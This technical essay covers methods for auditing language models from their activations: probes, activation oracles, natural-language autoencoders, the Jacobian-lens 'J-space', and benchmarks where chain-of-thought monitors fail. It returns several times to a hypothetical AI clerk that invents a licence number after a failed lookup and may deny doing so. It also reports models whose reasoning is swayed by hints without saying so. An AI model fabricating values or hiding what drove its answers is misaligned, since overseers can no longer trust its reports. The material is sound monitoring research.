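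The evidence that this particular direction matters is weaker than the jump to 98 per cent suggests. Kwon steered the model towards criticism and towards recognition on 24 messages, and counted how many more replies offered feedback when steered towards criticism. The learned direction gave a difference of 14 on the 3B model, but the best of 48 random directions gave 13. Steering towards recognition also cut feedback for people who had asked for it, from 77 to 7 per cent on one Qwen model, so steering may have overridden senders' wishes as much as it followed them.

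Three of the six models honoured the wish for recognition at least 82 per cent of the time without steering. Removing the learned direction from those models would show whether they rely on it. Probes for a different intent, whether someone wants support or practical help, were 71 to 86 per cent accurate, but steering with random directions changed the replies more than steering with the learned one.

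### What the model is ready to say

A direction can influence a model's behaviour even if the model can't report it. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tries to distinguish such directions from those the model can report, using the Jacobian lens. The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a vector that marks a general readiness to produce that token. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding up a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

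They then split each concept's representation into two parts. They had obtained the representation by recording the activation just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The first part, inside the J-space, was an approximation of the representation using 16 lens vectors, and it held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. The second part was the remainder.

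In one experiment, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item, such as soccer for rugby, using one part of the representation at a time at equal strength. In another experiment, the model had to work out an unstated step, as in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" with the lens vectors changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 90 such prompts, splitting a probe for the unstated step in the same way.

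| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers | Answer changed to fit the new step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a test of whether the part outside the J-space works by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. Holding the J-space part at its original value blocked that route, and the effect nearly vanished.

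The naming result partly follows from the method, because the researchers define lens vectors by their effect on what the model says. The reasoning result is harder to dismiss, since the model outputs neither "spider" nor "ant". Nanda found it persuasive, but his replication with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. Swaps had a weak positive effect on naming. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unstated step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

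The model can do some things with a concept without using the J-space. In a test on eight passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language the model named and which famous author it gave, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Another test used text wrapped at a fixed width. When the model continued the text, it broke lines at about the right column, though the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the researchers asked for it.

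### Influence without a report

Viswanath repeated the splitting experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and added an NLA. He injected each part of a concept's vector separately, asked the model whether it detected a thought, and gave the same activation to the NLA. The model's answers named the concept in 80 per cent of trials with the part inside the J-space and in none with the part outside it. The NLA's output named the concept in both cases. The outside part still raised the log-probability of the concept's word in neutral text by 14 to 21 on average.

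These figures depend on where the boundary of the J-space is drawn. Viswanath first defined the J-space by the 200 strongest directions of the lens. With 16 concepts, this reversed the result, and the model named the outside part about half the time and the inside part never. He then tried other sizes and chose 2,000 directions, which gave the cleanest separation, but he found no sharp edge to the J-space. The outside part also makes a word much more likely, which fits poorly with the idea that it lies outside what the model is disposed to say. The boundary needs testing on new concepts with the number of directions fixed in advance.

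A model can also fail to report information that is easy to decode. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected states linked to pain. At the point where the models gave their reports, the activations separated pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, yet the models almost never named pain. The one exception was a Llama model that, under one wording and dose, named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 in a text-only comparison. The type of test also matters. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, reported a swapped concept in 124 of 126 trials when it was already about to name something, but none of 97 concepts injected from outside became reportable.

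A concept can therefore be present in the activations and influence the output even when the model can't report it. The line-length count is the best evidence, because it arose without any injection, although the model could report it when asked. So a denial from the clerk is weak evidence. A representation of the number as invented could affect the wording of the email even if the model, when asked directly, answers that the number came from the records. A probe or an NLA might still detect that representation. To test for this, the auditor could use a Jacobian lens to split the probe's direction into parts inside and outside the J-space, swap only the outside part while holding the rest fixed, and check whether the email changes while the answer to the direct question stays the same.

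## Choosing behaviours to study that the model does not put into words

The tests so far take the behaviour as given, but an auditor who wants to compare readers, or train a better one, first has to choose behaviours to test them on. If the text reveals the behaviour, a reader can score well without using anything the model computed. If the activations hold no trace of it, every reader scores badly and the auditor cannot tell a good reader from a poor one.

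### Behaviours that the text gives away

Li and colleagues re-ran a benchmark in which an activation reader must supply a fact about something in a passage, such as a country's currency. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a trained reader of Llama 3.1 8B's activations averaged 0.64 over six such tasks. Llama also averaged 0.64 when given only the passage and the question. On Ministral 8B, plain prompting scored 0.68 and the reader scored 0.61. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a reader reads activations.

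A small change to a question can make it about the model rather than the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a model about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a square marked either the correct answer to every question or only wrong answers, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions included this pattern. Anyone who knows the answers can work out the pattern from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing kept the square but tested whether it had changed the model's answer, which is not stated in the transcript.

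Sometimes asking the model is enough. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B gave a detailed account of the film *Her*, with three errors among 14 facts. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were real errors. But asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well, so the researchers did not make detecting false statements one of their main tests. One film is very thin evidence, but they were right to compare the two methods before building a benchmark.

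Monitors that read a model's written reasoning face the same problem. According to *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, current language models already do so well on monitoring benchmarks that there is little room to show improvement. Some behaviours are missing from the reasoning, though. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), models reasoned about problems such as diagnosing thyroid disease. Certain attributes in the prompt influenced, on average, at least 19 per cent of the reasoning traces that ended in the answer under study, but the traces almost never mentioned this influence.

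Training a hidden behaviour into a model guarantees that it occurs, but makes it too easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model trained to keep a secret word carries that word into contexts where it doesn't belong, so an auditor can look for any concept in the reader's output that is absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, like the parameter names that led Gemma to give the wrong range for a function, so it doesn't stand out in the reader's output.

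### Behaviours that leave nothing to find

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle had to predict the result of a sum from activations taken just before Qwen3-32B answered. The oracle replied "the number 10" or "value of 12" whether the true result was 138 or −8,369. Qwen may not have worked out the harder sums by then, and no probe was run to check. But the oracle also failed on 1 + 1, which Qwen can certainly compute, so a missing result in the activations can't be the only explanation. A test with only the harder sums could not have shown whether the result was missing or the oracle had failed to read it.

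Training on such a target does more damage. An oracle is trained to predict the words of a reference answer. Suppose the question is which office a customer deals with, the activations hold no trace of it, and 40 per cent of the reference answers are "Leeds". The oracle minimises its training loss by giving each office a probability equal to its share of the reference answers, so "Leeds" gets 0.4. It never learns to reply "I can't tell", because that is never the reference answer. In use, it will name an office fluently even when the activations contain no information about it.

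Pass-or-fail grading has a similar effect, an argument that *I-CALM* (2026) summarises for language models in general. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, a guess never costs anything. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1 the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with c = 3 only above 75 per cent.

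Penalties can also produce vague answers. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout NLA training, accuracy improved mainly because the descriptions became less specific. Given a notice about a Korean language course, the ordinary NLA described a student group promoting Korean studies and got several details wrong. The penalised NLA described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing then limited the penalty to 50 iterations at the end of training, which improved accuracy and made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

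An auditor using an oracle that is already trained can at least detect some of its guesses. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Scoring each possible answer directly worked best when the auditor could list them. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal for any oracle.

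### Five checks on a candidate behaviour

An auditor can screen a candidate with the following checks before testing any reader on it. They run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Check | How to run it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs often enough | Sample the model many times on each prompt | Find situations that produce it more often, or drop the target |
| An independent fact supplies the label | Remove a cue and resample, or apply a rule to the records | Split the concept and keep the part that can be labelled |
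| The model does not report the behaviour | Ask about it in many wordings | Ask the model instead of using a reader |
| The text alone predicts it poorly | Try a strong language model and a classifier trained on words | Match the examples more closely, or drop the target |
| A probe finds it | Train on natural data, or transfer a curated probe | Move the reading position, rebuild the curated pairs, or split the concept; drop the target if every probe fails |

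If a candidate passes all five and the reader still misses it, the auditor should retrain the reader or choose another one.

How often a behaviour occurs can depend heavily on the source of the prompts. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that a Stanford professor thought a particular option was correct. On average, this raised the share of runs choosing that option by 41 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 58 on medical exam questions. The share rose by only 2 points on MMLU and did not rise on ARC, both easier sets. An auditor who used only the easier sets would have had almost nothing to study. If the auditor had pooled all four sets, a classifier could have predicted the label from the subject of the question.

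Some behaviours are frequent but too unstable to explain. Karvonen and colleagues removed cases where trivial changes to a prompt altered the output for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna. They also removed edits that changed several things at once.

A single run makes a poor label, because the model may do something else when sampled again from the same point. Ivanova and colleagues therefore sampled 50 continuations from chosen points in Qwen's reasoning, and kept a point only if at least 45 of them agreed on whether the model would soon stop reasoning. A point with a true agreement rate of 80 per cent would pass this test only about one time in 20. The test therefore leaves out points where the model could go either way.

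One objection to resampling is that anyone who can resample the model can get the answer without a reader. Companies, however, use readers on questions that nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept the objection but argue that the best available substitute for such a question is one of the same form with a checkable answer. A reader that fails on the substitute probably shouldn't be trusted on the real question, but success on the substitute is evidence only to the extent that the two questions are similar.

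To check whether the model reports the behaviour, the auditor should compute an AUROC from the probability the model gives to "yes", as it would for an oracle that tends to answer "No". When the model writes out its reasoning, the auditor also has to distinguish the facts the model uses from those it only lists. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, models often restated every attribute of a patient at the start and then ignored most of them.

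The text-only check often shows a flaw in the task's design. In an early version of the professor task, the hint could point to a wrong answer. Monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96 because checking whether the model had answered correctly was often enough to tell whether it had followed the hint. Ivanova and colleagues then made the hint always point to the correct answer, so that the model would give the same answer whether it followed the hint or reasoned independently.

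For the probe check, the decision table in the section on the transfer test applies unchanged.

### Author age, historical period and native language

Bazzani and Mossing wanted to study knowledge that a model has but cannot state. They looked for attributes of a text that should help a model predict the next word, but that assistant training probably does not teach it to name. They chose the age group of a blog post's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The data were 901 posts from three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 essays by speakers of nine languages. They removed every document that stated or directly implied its label.

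They then asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 wordings. Each time, Qwen saw either the document or NLA descriptions of activations from four to eight random positions in it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Awkward phrasing could explain a gap on one wording, but a gap on nearly all 32 is good evidence that Qwen cannot easily report the attribute from the text.

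The gap is weaker evidence that Qwen's activations hold the attribute. The NLA's verbalizer was first trained on notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 about which features of a passage best predict the next word. It may have learned to comment on style in ways that Qwen does not, and then worked out the author's age from a partial reconstruction of the post. A linear probe trained on the same documents would test this, but Bazzani and Mossing do not report one. Claude Opus 4.8, which grades the descriptions, could also guess an attribute from quoted fragments, so they instructed it to count only claims that the descriptions make about the author.

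Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen when it read the documents directly. Qwen3-8B therefore does not report the three attributes, but a stronger model can largely detect them. Author age was the hardest to detect, and the reader's scores on it soon levelled off. A test of this kind stops working as models improve, and Bazzani and Mossing expect the three attributes to work only for models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability. For any other model, they advise first checking that it cannot state the attribute and, if it can, choosing new ones.

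Another of their tests has a weaker label. Qwen answers 4,913 mathematics problems without written reasoning, and a judge decides whether the NLA's description mentions a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. But a technique can be plausible for a problem without being the one Qwen used. An NLA that recovered only the topic of the problem could often name a suitable technique, so the score is only weak evidence that it found any hidden reasoning. An independent label would need evidence of the technique Qwen used, for example from changing the problem so that one technique no longer works.

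### Nine tasks built on written reasoning

Ivanova and colleagues designed nine tasks that should be hard for a monitor to solve by reading a model's reasoning. All but one use Qwen3-32B. In three, the monitor predicts whether the model will soon stop reasoning, how confident it will say it was, or whether Gemma 3 27B will issue a command to shut itself down after a user has repeatedly called its answer wrong. In two, the monitor judges whether a user's stated preference or a professor's hint changed the answer. In another two, it judges whether the answer is rare or the reasoning unusually long compared with the model's usual runs on the same question. In the last two, it estimates how settled the answer is partway through the reasoning, or picks the sentences that a shortened version should keep.

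Most tasks have one test set of the same kind as the training data and another of a different kind. For example, methods for detecting the effect of a user's preference are trained on moral dilemmas from Reddit. The shifted test uses questions about whether Reddit comments are sarcastic, again with a user who states an opinion first. For the tasks about stopping and shutting down, the test set is always mathematics and logic puzzles, and the shifted condition instead changes the training data to chemistry, ethics, reading comprehension and general reasoning.

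The main score is the share of positive cases a method labels correctly multiplied by the share of negative cases it labels correctly. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, and a method that always answers "yes" scores zero. The table compares the best probe reported for each condition with GPT-5.2 reading the reasoning. The last row gives the share of variance explained, which is negative when a method does worse than always predicting the average.

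| Task | Probe, same kind of data | GPT-5.2, same kind of data | Probe, shifted data | GPT-5.2, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user's preference change the answer? | 0.81 | 0.83 | About chance | About chance |
| Did the professor's hint change the answer? | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Will the model report high or low confidence? | At most 0.48 | At most 0.48 | Near zero | Near chance |
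| How settled is the answer? (variance explained) | 0.42 | 0.25 | −0.88 | −1.64 |

The professor task comes closest to what an auditor wants. When the data shifted to questions about everyday physical problems, the probe kept its score, while GPT-5.2 lost most of its lead over guessing. The score of a classifier based on word frequencies also fell, from 0.65 to 0.40. But the 1,196 shifted runs came from only 20 questions, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference.

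On the preference task, the probes could have used a shortcut, because the runs in which the user's opinion changed the answer tended to be ones in which the model was unsure anyway. A baseline given only the model's uncertainty at each sentence had an AUROC of 0.83 on the shifted data, as good as the best methods. A probe that succeeds on this task may therefore be detecting indecision instead of deference. Sood's probes have the same ambiguity.

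Predicting when Qwen will stop reasoning shows why the text-only check needs more than one baseline. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on the shifted data, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance and predicted an imminent stop in at least 93 per cent of cases. With 58 test cases, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.90 is about 0.04, so the probes' success was not luck. But the word-frequency classifier also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin, so the text does contain the signal. GPT-5.2 missed it with at most a handful of examples, while the trained methods had more than 46,000. An auditor who had tried only GPT-5.2 would have wrongly concluded that the activations held information missing from the text.

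On the shutdown task, the linear probe clearly beat GPT-5.2 on the main score, but their AUROCs were similar. Most of the gap therefore came from a badly placed cut-off, so the task provides little evidence on whether activations add anything.

Spotting rare answers is the weakest target. Most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41, and Ivanova and colleagues cannot say whether the signal is subtle or absent. They keep the task because they would be impressed by a method that solved it. Keeping it is reasonable for an open challenge, but an auditor choosing between two readers, or training one, should leave the task out until some probe succeeds.

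A later version of the testbed, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers and an AI agent with interpretability tools. The human reviewers and monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. The best method varied by task. A combination of all methods, chosen by their scores on the familiar data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks with shifted data.

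Hard tasks of this kind tend to be artificial. Ivanova and colleagues concede that most of theirs do not resemble real use, largely because monitors already do well on realistic tasks. The five checks will also push any auditor toward artificial tasks, since each check removes behaviours that are easy to catch by ordinary means. A reader's failure on the remaining behaviours may therefore matter less in practice than it appears to.

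### Questions for training an oracle

Training questions need the same screening as test questions, but an oracle needs many thousands of them, too many to train a probe for each. Bauer and colleagues tried to build the screening into how they wrote the questions. The original oracles learned partly from LatentQA, a dataset of questions about the details of complicated prompts given to a model. Bauer and colleagues suspect that activations often do not hold those details in an accessible form, so an oracle would have to reconstruct the prompt or guess.

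For their replacement, Bauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a passage of the target model's own reasoning. Sonnet split it in two and wrote a question about the later part, such as why the model changes its approach there. The question had to be hard to answer even with the text of the earlier part reconstructed (targetedness), but plausibly answerable from that part's activations (solvability). The researchers then trained the oracle on the activations from the earlier part.

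Replacing LatentQA with these questions, and changing nothing else, raised the average score on their 11-test benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. This was the largest gain from any single change. All their changes together raised the score to 0.435 and made the oracle's answers more specific.

However, Sonnet never sees the activations, so it can only guess whether a question is solvable. Targetedness is uncertain too. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the same questions, giving it the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. The copy can also recompute the activations as it reads, so its success doesn't show that an outside reader could answer from the text alone.

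Two checks that take less work can be run after training. One of the 11 tests gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers the nearby words will give the same answer each time. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also recommends running the oracle with no activations, which shows how much it can answer from its own knowledge.

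A text-only model can also filter the questions. Jakkli et al. took 2,300 points in Qwen's reasoning where it was about to change course and asked an oracle why. About 230 answers were correct and specific, but only about 100 were left after they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. Without this filter, the oracle's success rate would have looked about twice as high.

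Karvonen and colleagues suggest training readers on their experiments with edited prompts, where the labels come from resampling rather than a language model's opinion. One complete investigation costs about one to two dollars with a leading model as investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. But it is still unclear whether activations contain the information needed to answer such questions. If they don't, the training would again reward guessing.

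### The clerk's invented number

The broken-tool tasks, which involve looking up identifiers, finding citations and checking a status, are the closest existing match to the clerk's case. They pass the first two checks, because Bazzani and Mossing chose tasks where the model reliably invents a value, and a broken tool cannot have supplied that value. In real logs, the label comes from the rule in the section on the transfer test.

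Bazzani and Mossing's check on what the model reports is incomplete because they required that Qwen not disclose the invention during the task but did not ask about it afterwards. The clerk's auditor should ask the model about both genuine and invented numbers at the end of each log, with questions such as "Which record did this number come from?" and "Did you make this number up?" Choosing the best of 32 wordings and scoring it on the same logs would exaggerate the model's honesty, so the auditor should choose the wording on half the logs and score it on the other half. If that wording reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on the second half, asking takes less effort than any method of reading activations.

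The original logs fail the text-only check because a capable monitor can see that the lookup failed and that a number followed. If the auditor only wants to catch inventions, reading the transcript is enough. To test whether the model registers the number as invented, however, the auditor needs the text to be the same in both classes. One option is to insert the same sentence, with the same digits, into a log where the lookup failed and one where it succeeded. But such data are off-policy, so the activations may lack the signal the auditor is looking for.

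The auditor can avoid this problem by splitting the concept. Clerks also quote figures such as renewal fees from memory, without calling a tool, so the transcript contains no error message. The auditor can label each figure by checking the fee schedule. A strong language model might still know the fees, so the auditor should prefer local or obscure ones. This only partly answers the original question, because a wrong fee may be an honest mistake, whereas the clerk invented the licence number after a failed search.

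A probe for either version needs one more control. When a model invents digits, several continuations are usually almost equally likely, whereas a copied number leaves little doubt about the next digit. A probe could succeed by detecting that uncertainty, so the auditor should compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the probabilities the model gave to the digits it wrote. Ivanova and colleagues similarly compared their methods with a measure of indecision.

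If the probe passes and the NLA's descriptions still omit the invention, the auditor has a good behaviour to study, and should first try reading a wider stretch of tokens. Bazzani and Mossing sampled 48 descriptions of each invented value, and on logs with nothing invented, about 1 per cent of descriptions were false alarms. If false alarms were independent, 38 per cent of such logs would have at least one in 48 descriptions. Requiring three would cut this to about 1 per cent. False alarms probably cluster in particular logs, so the auditor should set the threshold on logs from the same company with nothing invented.

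Because scores on the fabrication task vary so much between training runs, the auditor should train several copies of each reader design before choosing a design. The auditor should also repeat the five checks whenever the company changes its model, because the new model may write that the lookup failed.
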